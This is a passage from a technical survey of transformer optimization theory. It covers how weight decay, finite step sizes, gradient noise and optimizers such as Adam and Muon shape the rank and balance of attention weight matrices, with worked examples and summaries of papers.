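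$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(K^\top K-Q^\top Q\right)=-2\lambda\left(K^\top K-Q^\top Q\right),$$

so any initial imbalance fades exponentially. If $K$ and $Q$ stay bounded, the difference between the two penalized losses also goes to zero exponentially. The pressure toward low rank can therefore begin long before training converges.

The earlier two-layer example, whose target has singular values 4 and 1, shows how this differs from an implicit bias. With $\lambda=1.5$, the final singular values are as follows.

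| what trains | singular values | rank |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ or its factors, no decay | 4 and 1 | 2 |
| $W$, with decay | 1.6 and 0.4 | 2 |
| factors, with decay | 2.5 and 0 | 1 |

Weight decay on $W$ divides every singular value by $1+\lambda$, whereas decay on the factors subtracts $\lambda$ from each one and sets any smaller than $\lambda$ to zero. From balanced, aligned weights, each singular value follows $d\sigma/dt=2\sigma(s-\lambda-\sigma)$, where $s$ is the corresponding singular value of the target. This is the equation without decay, with $s$ replaced by $s-\lambda$. Small initial weights only delay the learning of the weaker component, but decay on the factors keeps it at zero permanently if $\lambda$ is larger than its target singular value.

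Language models are usually trained with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaled gradient step. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that when AdamW converges, it can approximately solve the penalized problem with strength $\varepsilon\lambda$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant in Adam's denominator. This requires gradients much smaller than $\varepsilon$, which was $10^{-8}$ in their language models, and ordinary noisy training does not get close to gradients that small. The evidence for AdamW therefore has to come from experiments.

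### Attention trained with and without decay

Kobayashi and colleagues varied the weight decay on attention weights while keeping it fixed in all other layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values, starting from the largest, needed to reach 95% of the sum of them all. If all singular values are equal, this share is about 95%.

The first experiment used a two-layer, attention-only transformer that had to recall which of 20 symbols had followed a given symbol earlier in the sequence. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank of both the key-query and the value-output matrices. It also made the imbalance between the factors of each matrix fade faster, as the theory for gradient flow predicts, even though the model was trained with AdamW.

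The same relationship held in a 125-million-parameter language model trained on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 24 hours. In both, a weight decay of 0.1, the value reported for GPT-3, LLaMA and LLaMA 2, gave a noticeably lower rank than no weight decay.

For the language model, they also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better). The table shows some of their results, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.03.

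| decay on feed-forward layers | attention decay 0 | attention decay 0.1 | attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that reducing the rank of attention too much hurts language models, but the table supports only a weaker version of this claim. Increasing attention decay from 0.1 to 0.25 raised perplexity by 0.03 to 0.10, but perplexity was still about the same as without attention decay, or slightly lower. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank either, because decay also shrinks the weights and changes how far each step moves them relative to their size.

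### What pretrained weights can show

Kobayashi and colleagues also examined LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters and a pretrained vision transformer. They had no versions trained without weight decay for comparison, so they checked whether the query and key matrices were balanced. Matching rows of the two matrices had nearly equal norms, and in almost every head the nuclear norm of their product nearly equaled $\frac12(\|K\|_F^2+\|Q\|_F^2)$. They took this as a sign that weight decay had affected the rank of these models.

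However, this near-equality is consistent with the theory of decay but is not evidence for it, because random matrices show it too. Suppose $K$ and $Q$ have independent random entries of equal variance, $d$ rows and $d_k$ columns, with $d$ much larger than $d_k$. Then $K^\top K$ and $Q^\top Q$ are both close to the same multiple of the identity, and the two norms differ by a fraction of about $d_k/(4d)$, which is less than 1% for a LLaMA 2 head with $d=4{,}096$ and $d_k=128$. Gradient flow without decay would preserve this balance between $K^\top K$ and $Q^\top Q$.

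Value and output matrices can provide a better test if they start at different scales. In the 125-million-parameter model, the output matrices started at about one-seventh the scale of the value matrices. Gradient flow would preserve that imbalance without weight decay, but weight decay would remove it.

### Larger models and newer architectures

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank measurements in Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models that they trained with different amounts of weight decay. They confirmed that more decay lowers the rank. However, the usual value of 0.1 left the attention matrices of OLMo-2 models with 1.5 billion parameters at nearly full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the key-query matrices but hardly affected the value-output matrices. In the Llama-2 models, the value-output rank stayed stable up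 to a decay of 1.0, but both the rank and performance collapsed at higher values.

The total amount of decay may explain part of the disagreement over a weight decay of 0.1. The sum of $\eta\lambda$ over all steps is about 5.6 for the language model of Kobayashi and colleagues, but about 0.3 for the OLMo-2 models trained on 30 billion tokens. Decay alone would shrink weights by a factor of about 280 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Consistent with this, OLMo-2 models trained on seven times as many tokens had lower ranks with the same $\lambda$. But the publicly released OLMo-2 model was trained for even longer and still has nearly full rank. Han and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule also matters.

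The difference between key-query and value-output matrices is consistent with the nuclear-norm argument. At a minimum of the penalized loss, a direction remains in a matrix only if strengthening it would lower the unpenalized loss at a rate of $\lambda$. The same penalty can therefore remove many directions from one matrix and few from another, depending on how much those directions help lower the unpenalized loss.

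Lower rank also did not consistently hurt these models. With 20 training tokens per parameter, weight decays between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the best validation loss. With 140 tokens per parameter, a decay of 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3 (2.609 against 2.621), but the model trained with 0.3 did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that low rank makes models more adaptable. However, weight decay also reduced overfitting and made information in the models' representations easier to read out, so their experiments do not show which effect improved the fine-tuning results.

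The theorem does not cover some newer architectures. Query-key normalization rescales queries and keys before comparing them, so the logits no longer depend only on $KQ^\top$. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) points out that, with this normalization, decay changes only the overall scale of the matrices once the task's gradients vanish. In small tests on modular addition, a decay based on the nuclear norm quickly lowered the rank of the query and key matrices. Key-query rank was lower under strong decay in both Llama-2 and OLMo-2, but the theorem does not directly explain the OLMo-2 result because OLMo-2, unlike Llama-2, uses query-key normalization.

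Two other 2026 papers suggest that ordinary decay is a weak way to produce low rank:

- *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) penalizes the nuclear norm of each weight matrix directly. In LLaMA models with 124 to 500 million parameters, this made low-rank compression work better than ordinary decay did at the same validation loss.
- *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies Bayesian learning, which averages over many possible weights instead of choosing the best ones. Decay on $K$ and $Q$ then acts like a nuclear-norm penalty only on large singular values. On small ones it acts like a Frobenius-norm penalty, which shrinks them without setting them to zero.

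In a smaller experiment, *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) compared two-layer transformers trained with weight decay of 0 and 0.8. Weight decay shrank the query and key matrices and made their rows align in both layers.

### Singular values in theory and in measurement

*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) predicts the whole distribution of singular values, not only the rank, for a simplified attention head. The head's keys and queries share one matrix $K$, so that $W=KK^\top$, and it has no trainable value matrix. The tokens are random Gaussian vectors, and another attention matrix $S_0$ generates the targets, with added noise. Because $\|K\|_F^2=\|KK^\top\|_*$, weight decay on $K$ is exactly a nuclear-norm penalty on $W$ here. The analysis lets the length $d$ of the token vectors grow, with the number of examples proportional to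 $d^2$. It is a calculation with a proof sketch, not a complete proof.

The predicted eigenvalues of the trained $W$ come from those of $S_0$ in two steps:

1. Limited data and noise blur the distribution. The blur is generally wider when the test error is larger.
2. Decay subtracts a cutoff from each eigenvalue and sets the result to zero if it would be negative. With a cutoff of 0.6, for example, blurred eigenvalues of 3, 1 and 0.4 become 2.4, 0.4 and 0.

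With little data, the nonzero singular values form a single group. With more data, they split into a group of large values that matches the target and a group of small values left over from the noise. Many other singular values are exactly zero. Simulations with Adam at $d=200$ closely matched these predictions.

Boncoraglio and colleagues also compared this head with one that trains $W$ directly under a Frobenius penalty. If the target has low rank $p_0$, the factorized head needs on the order of $dp_0$ examples to learn it, while the direct one needs on the order of $d^2$. The theory describes minimizers of a penalized loss, even as the decay goes to zero, so it explains the effect of weight decay but not how gradient descent would behave without it.

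Measurements on real models match the prediction only in part. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B with the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law gives for a large random matrix. For a $1{,}024\times1{,}024$ matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, that range is 0 to 1.28. Query, key and value matrices had outliers above the range, while attention-output matrices stayed close to random. The outliers' singular vectors aligned with the main directions of the layers' inputs, which suggests that the outliers hold learned features. But the range is only a rough dividing line, because trained weights are not random Gaussian matrices and can have heavy-tailed spectra (*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, 2026).

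The outliers agree with the theory's group of large values, but the matrices also keep many small, nonzero singular values. Some of these matter, since Staats and colleagues found that removing small singular values did much more damage after fine-tuning than before it. They also cite earlier work in which transformers' features were often low-rank but their weights were not. The comparison is indirect because the theory describes the key-query matrix of one head, whereas Staats and colleagues measured query and key matrices separately.

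Outliers in the spectrum are not evidence for weight decay over implicit bias, because adding a low-rank update to a random starting matrix produces them without any decay. The random part of the spectrum is more informative, because decay shrinks it wherever the gradient does not rebuild it.

### A preference for simpler functions

A model can have low-rank weights without computing a simple function, and it can learn simple functions first without having low-rank weights. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of the functions directly, by how many tokens must interact for a model to make its predictions. A pairwise model adds up separate contributions from each visible token, whereas a third-order model can also use combinations of two visible tokens to predict a third.

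They built artificial versions of WikiText-103, called clones, that keep only interactions up to a chosen order. They made each clone by training a transformer and sampling text from it. The transformer's attention weights depend on token positions but not on content, and it squares the signals between layers. With $n$ layers, it can represent interactions up to order $2^{n-1}+1$, which is 2, 3 and 5 for one, two and three layers.

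They then trained an ordinary BERT-like model with four attention blocks on the real text and tested it on the clones. For about 20 epochs, its losses on all clones were similar. After about 60 epochs, the losses on low-order clones stopped improving, but the loss on a clone with high-order interactions kept falling. They report a similar pattern in GPT-style models and on TinyStories.

Rende and colleagues showed the stages more clearly in a controlled experiment, training three position-based layers on artificial sequences with fourth-order interactions. The loss plateaued at the level of the best pairwise model, then at that of the best third-order model. The third layer's weights changed first, then the second's, then the first's.

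Gradient flow for a two-layer version helps explain this order. Skip connections carry the tokens directly to the last layer, so that layer can learn pairwise interactions while the first layer is still at zero. The first layer's gradient is proportional to its own weights, so small weights grow slowly at first, as they do near a saddle point.

This is evidence for an implicit bias in the order of learning, since the mechanism does not require weight decay. We can infer little from it about the rank of trained attention matrices, and it does not show that training would favor a low-order function over a high-order one that fit the data equally well. In natural text, the model may also learn low-order interactions first simply because they provide a stronger signal.

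### Observations that separate the two explanations

The table compares what each explanation predicts for a head with separate keys and queries.

| observation | implicit bias alone | weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| rank falls as decay increases | not predicted | predicted |
| low rank appears without decay | predicted for small initial weights | not predicted |
| weak but useful directions | can appear with longer training | stay absent if their benefit is below $\lambda$ |
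| effect of the initial imbalance between $K$ and $Q$ | persists | fades |
| $K^\top K\approx Q^\top Q$ after a balanced start | predicted | predicted |
| lower nuclear norm than when training $W$ directly | predicted in some settings | predicted |

Only the first four rows can help distinguish between the explanations. Experiments by Kobayashi, Han and their colleagues address the first row and show that weight decay reduces rank. OLMo-2's attention matrices have nearly full rank at a weight decay of 0.1, so implicit bias does not reliably produce low-rank attention matrices in large models. This does not refute the theory for small initial weights, because standard initial weights are too large for it to apply. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found low rank without weight decay in the change from the initial weights, which can be low-rank even when the final matrix is not.

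The last row affects how to interpret theorems about attention. Tarzanagh and colleagues derived their nuclear-norm solution by explicitly constraining the norms of $K$ and $Q$. Vanishing weight decay would select the same kind of solution, so we can't tell from the solution alone which mechanism produced it.

A more direct test would keep $K$ and $Q$ separate but penalize $\|KQ^\top\|_F^2$ instead of the size of each factor. This would remove the explicit nuclear-norm penalty while still running gradient descent on the factors, showing how much of the low-rank structure remains without that penalty. Varying the initial scale would show whether what remains depends on small initial weights.

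## What large steps and random noise change

Weight decay removes the imbalance between two factors directly. Plain gradient descent also removes some of it, because the conservation law for gradient flow holds only approximately when steps have a finite size. For the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ with $r=ab-1$, one step of size $\eta$ replaces $a$ by $a-\eta rb$ and $b$ by $b-\eta ra$. After squaring and subtracting, the terms of order $\eta$ cancel:

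$$a_{\text{new}}^2-b_{\text{new}}^2=(1-\eta^2r^2)\,(a^2-b^2).$$

Each step with step size $\eta$ reduces $a^2-b^2$ by a fraction of order $\eta^2$. Training takes on the order of $1/\eta$ steps, so the total fractional reduction is of order $\eta$. When training starts from $(a,b)=(2,0)$, $a^2-b^2$ falls by 1.5% over the whole run with a step size of 0.1, and by 0.12% with a step size of 0.01.

The same calculation for the keys and queries of an attention head, with $G$ the gradient for $W=KQ^\top$, changes $K^\top K-Q^\top Q$ by

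$$\eta^2\left(Q^\top G^\top GQ-K^\top GG^\top K\right).$$

If $K$ and $Q$ are single numbers, this term reduces the imbalance, as in the two-weight problem. If they are matrices, it can increase it. For example, if $K$ and $Q$ each have one column, $k=(0,2)$ and $q=(1,0)$, and $G$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0, then $\|k\|^2-\|q\|^2$ rises from 3 to $3+\eta^2$. The same can happen in two-layer linear networks, unless their singular vectors line up with those of the gradient.

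### The stability limit

Near a minimum with sharpness $S$, a small displacement $x$ along the steepest direction becomes $(1-\eta S)x$ after one step. It shrinks only if

$$S<\frac2\eta .$$

In the two-weight problem, every point with $ab=1$ is a minimum, and its sharpness is $a^2+b^2$. With a step size of 0.5, the sharpness limit for stability is 4. The minimum at $(2,0.5)$ has a sharpness of 4.25, so gradient descent cannot settle there. Each step reverses the sign of a small error and makes it about 12.5% larger. The balanced minimum $(1,1)$ has a sharpness of 2 and is stable at this step size.

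Gradient flow from $(2,0.51)$ would end almost exactly at $(2,0.5)$. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 oscillates instead, and the error grows to about 0.2 over 25 steps. Larger errors shrink $a^2-b^2$ faster, which lowers the sharpness until the oscillation dies out. Training ends near $(1.86,0.54)$, where the sharpness is 3.76. The large step size therefore leads to a more balanced minimum than gradient flow would reach, with the same product $ab$.

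### A corrected loss for moderate steps

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a modified loss whose gradient flow stays closer to gradient descent. Following the flow of a loss $\tilde L$ for time $\eta$ moves the weights by

$$-\eta\nabla\tilde L+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla^2\tilde L\,\nabla\tilde L$$

up to terms of order $\eta^3$. For this to equal the gradient descent step $-\eta\nabla L$, the gradient of $\tilde L$ must contain the extra term $\frac\eta2\nabla^2L\,\nabla L$. That term is itself a gradient, which gives

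$$\tilde L=L+\frac\eta4\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

One step of gradient descent differs from the corrected flow by order $\eta^3$ and from the original flow by order $\eta^2$. In the two-weight problem, the corrected flow reduces $a^2-b^2$ at the rate $\eta r^2(a^2-b^2)$, which matches the exact result above to leading order. Barrett and Dherin trained this model and found that larger steps led to minima with smaller norms. They also found that adding the gradient penalty to an image classifier's loss improved its test accuracy.

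The correction applies only to moderate steps. If the gradient is analytic and at most $M$ within distance $R$ of the start, the step size must be below a constant times $R/M$. Barrett and Dherin argued from their experiments that the step sizes this bound allows overlap substantially with the usual range, but they did not calculate the bound for real networks.

The corrected loss cannot describe instability at a minimum, because it has the same minima as the original loss and its flow is stable there. At $(2,0.5)$ with a step size of 0.5, this flow predicts that a small error along the steepest direction shrinks to about 1% of its size in one step, but the actual error changes sign and grows.

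### The edge of stability

Practical networks often reach the stability limit during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained many architectures by gradient descent on the full training set. The sharpness usually rose to $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over longer ones. When they reduced the step size partway through training, the sharpness rose again to the new limit.

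Avoiding this regime can take many more steps. Along the gradient flow of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Training with a step size that stayed below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16.

Gradient flow can also become a poor approximation to gradient descent before the sharpness reaches $2/\eta$. Many of the networks followed it closely up to that point, but a deep linear network and a transformer did not.

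Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the oscillation does not grow forever. Let $x$ be the displacement along the steepest direction and $y=S-2/\eta$ the excess sharpness. Keeping third derivatives of the loss gives approximately

$$x_{\text{new}}=-(1+\eta y)\,x,\qquad y_{\text{new}}=y+\eta\left(A-\tfrac12Bx^2\right),$$

where $A=-\nabla L\cdot\nabla S$ measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness and $B=\|\nabla S\|^2$. Training then repeats a cycle:

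1. The sharpness rises past the limit.
2. The oscillation grows.
3. Once $x^2>2A/B$, the oscillation pushes the sharpness down.
4. The sharpness falls below the limit and the oscillation shrinks.

Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to a method that takes gradient steps but projects the weights back to where $S\le2/\eta$. They assumed that only one direction is unstable and that ordinary descent keeps raising the sharpness. The second assumption fails in the two-weight example once training is near a minimum, because $\nabla L$ and therefore $A$ are close to zero, so the sharpness does not rise back to 4 after dropping to 3.76. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues describe the same difference between matrix factorization, which often ends well below the limit, and neural networks, which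 end just below it.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, averaged out the oscillations. With time counted in steps, their central flow for one unstable direction is

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\left[\nabla L+\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S\right],\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{-2\,\nabla L\cdot\nabla S}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillation, determined by requiring the sharpness to stay at $2/\eta$. A general version handles several unstable directions. The derivation is heuristic and covers only full-batch training, but its predictions were accurate. For a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow. Barrett and Dherin's correction was slightly more accurate than gradient flow below the stability limit and failed beyond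 it.

### Theorems for large steps

For logistic regression on separable data, large steps do not change the final direction of the weights. Wu and Braverman (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that gradient descent with any constant step size minimizes the loss in the long run. The weights go to infinity along the maximum-margin direction, while their component perpendicular to it converges to a fixed vector.

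The exponential loss has no such guarantee. With the signed points $(0.1,1)$ and $(0.1,-1)$, a step size of 4 and the start $(0,1)$, the second weight moves to $-8.4$ and then to about 15,700, and the next gradient is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. Under the logistic loss, that weight can change by at most 4 per step, because each example's contribution to the gradient is bounded.

Large steps can speed up logistic regression. With small steps, reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) describes a 2024 result that reduces this to roughly $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ for suitable large steps. It also reports counterexamples on data that are not separable, where large steps fail to converge from some starting points even though the minimum is stable.

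For regression with a diagonal linear network, $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$, the effect of finite steps follows from a short calculation. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to $w_i$, one step multiplies $u_i$ by $1-2\eta g_i$ and $v_i$ by $1+2\eta g_i$. The product $u_iv_i$, which gradient flow keeps at $\alpha^2$, therefore changes by the factor

$$1-4\eta^2g_i^2 .$$

Large steps act like smaller initial weights, as Bartolomaeus and Rauhut found, but they reduce the effective initial weights most for coordinates with large gradients. In the equation $w_1+2w_2=5$, the second coordinate always has twice the gradient of the first, so finite steps reduce its advantage. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of 0.04, gradient descent ends near $(0.22,2.39)$, which is less sparse than the gradient flow solution near $(0.155,2.42)$.

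For deep matrix factorization, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, proved that the balanced minimum is the flattest one. Its sharpness is

$$L\,\sigma_1^{2-2/L},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the target's largest singular value. For $\sigma_1=4$, this gives 8 with two layers and about 19 with three, so the largest stable step size falls from 0.25 to about 0.105.

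Beyond this limit, gradient descent can oscillate indefinitely without diverging. In the two-weight problem with a step size of 1.1, the product $ab$ eventually alternates between 0.66 and 1.25 if training starts close enough to the balanced minimum. Each pair of steps in this cycle removes 20% of the remaining imbalance. Ghosh and colleagues proved similar results for deeper networks with small initial weights. Within an upper limit on the step size, a singular value $\sigma$ oscillates when $L\sigma^{2-2/L}$ exceeds $2/\eta$. In a three-layer example with target singular values 10, 9.5 and 9, oscillation begins at step sizes of about 0.031, 0.033 and 0.036 respectively. At 0.032, only the largest singular value keeps oscillating.

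These proofs assume that the layers' singular vectors already align with each other and with the target, which splits the problem into separate equations for the singular values. The target matrix is also fully known, so large steps affect how it is factored across the layers and whether training converges, but not which matrix fits.

*Global Stability and Loss Convergence in Matrix Factorization*, from November 2026, proves that the loss converges for a class of factorization problems that includes cross-entropy. Convergence of the loss alone does not determine which of several solutions training reaches.

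### Gradient noise

*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) applies Barrett and Dherin's correction to each batch of examples, adding $\frac\eta4\|\nabla L_B\|^2$ to the batch loss $L_B$. The average of this squared norm over batches is $\|\nabla L\|^2$ plus the variance of the batch gradients, so the penalty is larger where gradients differ more between batches.

In a diagonal linear network, the noise enters through the same factor, $1-4\eta^2g_i^2$, with $g_i$ now computed from the batch. Full-batch steps shrink the products $u_iv_i$ unevenly, but the noise shrinks them all by similar amounts if the inputs have similar variance in every coordinate. The effect is then close to using a smaller $\alpha$, which favors sparse solutions.

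*Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) describes a 2021 result by Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion. Noise pushes diagonal networks toward the sparse regime, but it has little effect unless the initial weights are near the transition between regimes.

Noise also aligns the layers of a two-layer linear network. Let $w_i$ be the weights from input $i$ to the hidden layer and $a$ the output weights. The matrix

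$$C_i=w_ia^\top-aw_i^\top$$

is zero when the two vectors are parallel. Suppose the error $e$ is pure noise, independent of the input and equally likely to have either sign, and the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance. The terms of order $\eta$ then average to zero, and one step multiplies $C_i$ on average by $1-\eta^2\,\mathbb E[e^2]$. This has the same form as the factor that shrinks the imbalance in the two-weight problem.

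Varre, Vladarean and colleagues (2023), in *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, proved alignment for a continuous model driven only by noise. In this model, the expected size of $C_i$ goes to zero from any initial scale, even though the weights grow without bound. In a regression experiment with noisy labels, one singular value of the hidden layer grew and the others decayed, whereas without noise the others stayed constant. They left open the case that combines noise with an ordinary gradient.

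### One-way jumps to lower rank

Noise can also lower the rank of the end-to-end matrix when training uses weight decay. Wang and Jacot studied matrix completion using linear networks with more than two layers and a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on all the weights. This loss has local minima of different ranks, and gradient descent can get stuck at one with a higher rank than is needed to fit the data.

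Depth makes low rank hard to leave. Let every layer have the singular value $s$ in some direction, and let $g$ be the rate at which the data term would fall as the end-to-end singular value grew. Gradient flow then gives

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=s\left(g\,s^{L-2}-2\lambda\right).$$

With two layers, a small $s$ grows whenever $g>2\lambda$. With three or more layers, a small enough $s$ shrinks no matter how useful the direction is. For example, when $L=3$, $g=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, $s$ shrinks if it is below $0.2$.

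Random sampling can push a singular value below this threshold. If training draws entries from the same $r$ columns for long enough, weight decay shrinks what the network has learned about the other columns. Wang and Jacot proved that, for small enough $\lambda$ and $\eta$ and every $r\ge1$, stochastic gradient descent eventually enters a region of approximate rank $r$ or less and never leaves it. Training for too long therefore leads to rank one, even if the data require a higher rank.

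This contradicts a common approximation of stochastic gradient descent as gradient descent with Gaussian noise of constant size, because with that kind of noise, training could always jump back to a higher rank.

The theorem gives only a weak guarantee of how soon a jump occurs. Its lower bound on the probability of a jump within $T$ steps is $(r/d)^T$, where $d$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix and $T$ is at least of order $1/(\lambda\eta)$. For a $2\times2$ matrix with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\eta=0.2$, the bound is about $10^{-15}$ at $T=50$. In the paper's experiment with these settings and three layers, a jump occurred after about 2,000 steps.

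That experiment used a matrix with three known entries, 1, 0.25 and 1, which has rank one only if the missing entry is 4. At different times during training, Wang and Jacot branched off runs with less weight decay and smaller steps. Only the branches that started after the jump recovered the missing entry. In a harder version with 0.1 in place of 0.25, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

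The proof samples entries with replacement, while ordinary training usually goes through all examples once per epoch, which limits how long it can go without sampling a column. The jumps also depend on weight decay, so they show how noise strengthens an explicit penalty, not what noise does alone.

### Attention at large step sizes

In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness of the transformer trained on WikiText-2 also rose to $2/\eta$ and stayed there. This result and the central-flow results for the vision transformer show that the edge of stability occurs in networks with attention, but they do not show what attention contributes.

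A simple calculation suggests one way in which concentrated attention can make training unstable. Suppose a head must produce a target $y$ from perpendicular tokens of length 1, with the loss $\tfrac12\|V^\top\bar x-y\|^2$ and $\bar x=\sum_j\alpha_jx_j$. The sharpness with respect to the value matrix is

$$\|\bar x\|^2=\sum_j\alpha_j^2 .$$

With 100 tokens, the curvature of the loss with respect to $V$ is 0.01 when attention is uniform and 1 when one token gets all the attention, so the largest stable step size for $V$ falls from 200 to 2 as attention concentrates. The curvature increases less if all tokens share a large common component, because averaging does not cancel that component.

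As in the linear theory, each step in an attention head with diagonal $K$ and $Q$ multiplies $k_j^2-q_j^2$ by exactly $1-\eta^2g_j^2$, where $g_j$ is the gradient with respect to $k_jq_j$. But the key and query weights can behave differently once attention saturates, because $g_j$ is then close to zero and large steps hardly rebalance them.

Finite step size has little effect during the early plateaus of linear attention. Near zero, three equal factors of size $r$ grow at the rate $sr^2$, and Barrett and Dherin's correction subtracts $\eta s^2r^3$ from that rate. For $s=0.16$, $r=0.01$ and $\eta=1$, the correction slows growth by 0.16%. The theory of gradual learning is therefore more robust to step size at the start of each stage than after the weights have grown.

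Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, studied the same linear attention model under sharpness-aware minimization. This method computes the gradient after moving the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. To first order, it adds the penalty $\rho\|\nabla L\|$, which resembles Barrett and Dherin's correction. For a head learning a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, they derived

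$$\frac{dv}{dt}=\lambda^2v^2-\frac{2\rho}{\sqrt3}\,\lambda^2v ,$$

where the last term is absent for ordinary gradient flow. They concluded that sharpness-aware training learns the directions at more even speeds, and their simulations showed more evenly spaced drops in the loss.

The equation predicts that the penalty has only a small effect when the initial weights are small. With $v=0.01$ at the start and $\rho=0.0043$, reaching the final value takes 16.03 times as long for an eigenvalue of 0.1 as for 0.4, compared with 16.04 times without the penalty. If $v$ starts below $2\rho/\sqrt3$, the equation predicts that $v$ never grows. The analysis assumes infinitely small steps, so it does not describe oscillations.

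Some attention theorems use a large step. For example, Han and Ghoshdastidar's training schedule includes one large attention step between updates of the output weights. Using a single step avoids the main difficulty, which is analyzing many steps during which the loss can rise.

Two parts of the linear proofs are missing for attention in this regime. Ghosh and colleagues need the singular vectors to stay aligned so that they can treat each singular value separately. In a softmax head, $G$ depends on the current attention weights, so its singular vectors can rotate as those weights change. Ghosh and colleagues also note that softmax has a different symmetry from a linear network, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged. They leave the effect of this symmetry on the oscillations to future work.

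The other missing part is which tokens attention selects. Wu and Braverman's result is about a convex loss with one limiting direction, whereas attention can have several locally optimal choices of tokens. Sheen and colleagues ruled out the wrong choices by starting from a low enough loss and using the fact that gradient flow never raises it. At the edge of stability the loss rises temporarily, so their argument no longer rules out attention moving to the wrong token.

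Wang and Jacot's mechanism does not apply to keys and queries alone either, because $KQ^\top$ has only two factors, so a weak direction can grow again whenever its benefit exceeds the penalty. Linear attention has three factors when its value weights are also small, so by the same calculation a head could become trapped near zero, but their theorem does not cover that model.

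## What momentum, Adam and Muon change

Developers rarely train large transformers with plain gradient descent. They usually use Adam or AdamW, and more recently some have used Muon. These optimizers change the direction of a step as well as its length, so they can lead to different solutions than gradient descent does, even when steps are tiny and every gradient uses all the training data.

### The update rules

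Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$. Momentum replaces it with a running average:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_tm_t .$$

With $\beta_1=0.9$, the current gradient counts for 10% of the step, the previous one for 9%, and so on.

Sign descent keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. Adam behaves similarly if the gradient changes slowly. It also averages the squared gradients and divides by their square root, entry by entry:

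$$v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

When the gradient is nearly constant, $m_t\approx g_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}\approx|g_t|$, so Adam's ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is approximately the sign of the gradient in each coordinate. The stability constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages during the first steps, when they are biased toward their initial value of zero.

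Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. If the averaged gradient has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon keeps the singular vectors, sets every nonzero singular value to 1, and moves the weights along $-UV^\top$. In practice, it approximates $UV^\top$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication called Newton–Schulz iterations.

### A margin for each norm

Without averaging, each of these methods takes the step of a given length that lowers the loss most, to first order. They differ in how they measure length. Gradient descent uses the Euclidean or Frobenius norm, sign descent uses the largest absolute entry, and Muon uses the largest singular value (the spectral norm).

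For the single signed point $(2,1)$, the gradient is always a multiple of $(2,1)$. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves along $(2,1)$ and sign descent moves along $(1,1)$. The direction $(2,1)$ has the larger Euclidean margin, 2.24 against 2.12. If we divide by the largest entry instead of the Euclidean norm, $(1,1)$ has the larger margin, 3 against 2.5.

To include Muon, take a single signed example that is a matrix,

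$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

and let the model output $\langle W,A\rangle$. Each column of the table gives this output divided by one norm of $W$.

| direction of $W$ | Frobenius norm | largest entry | spectral norm |
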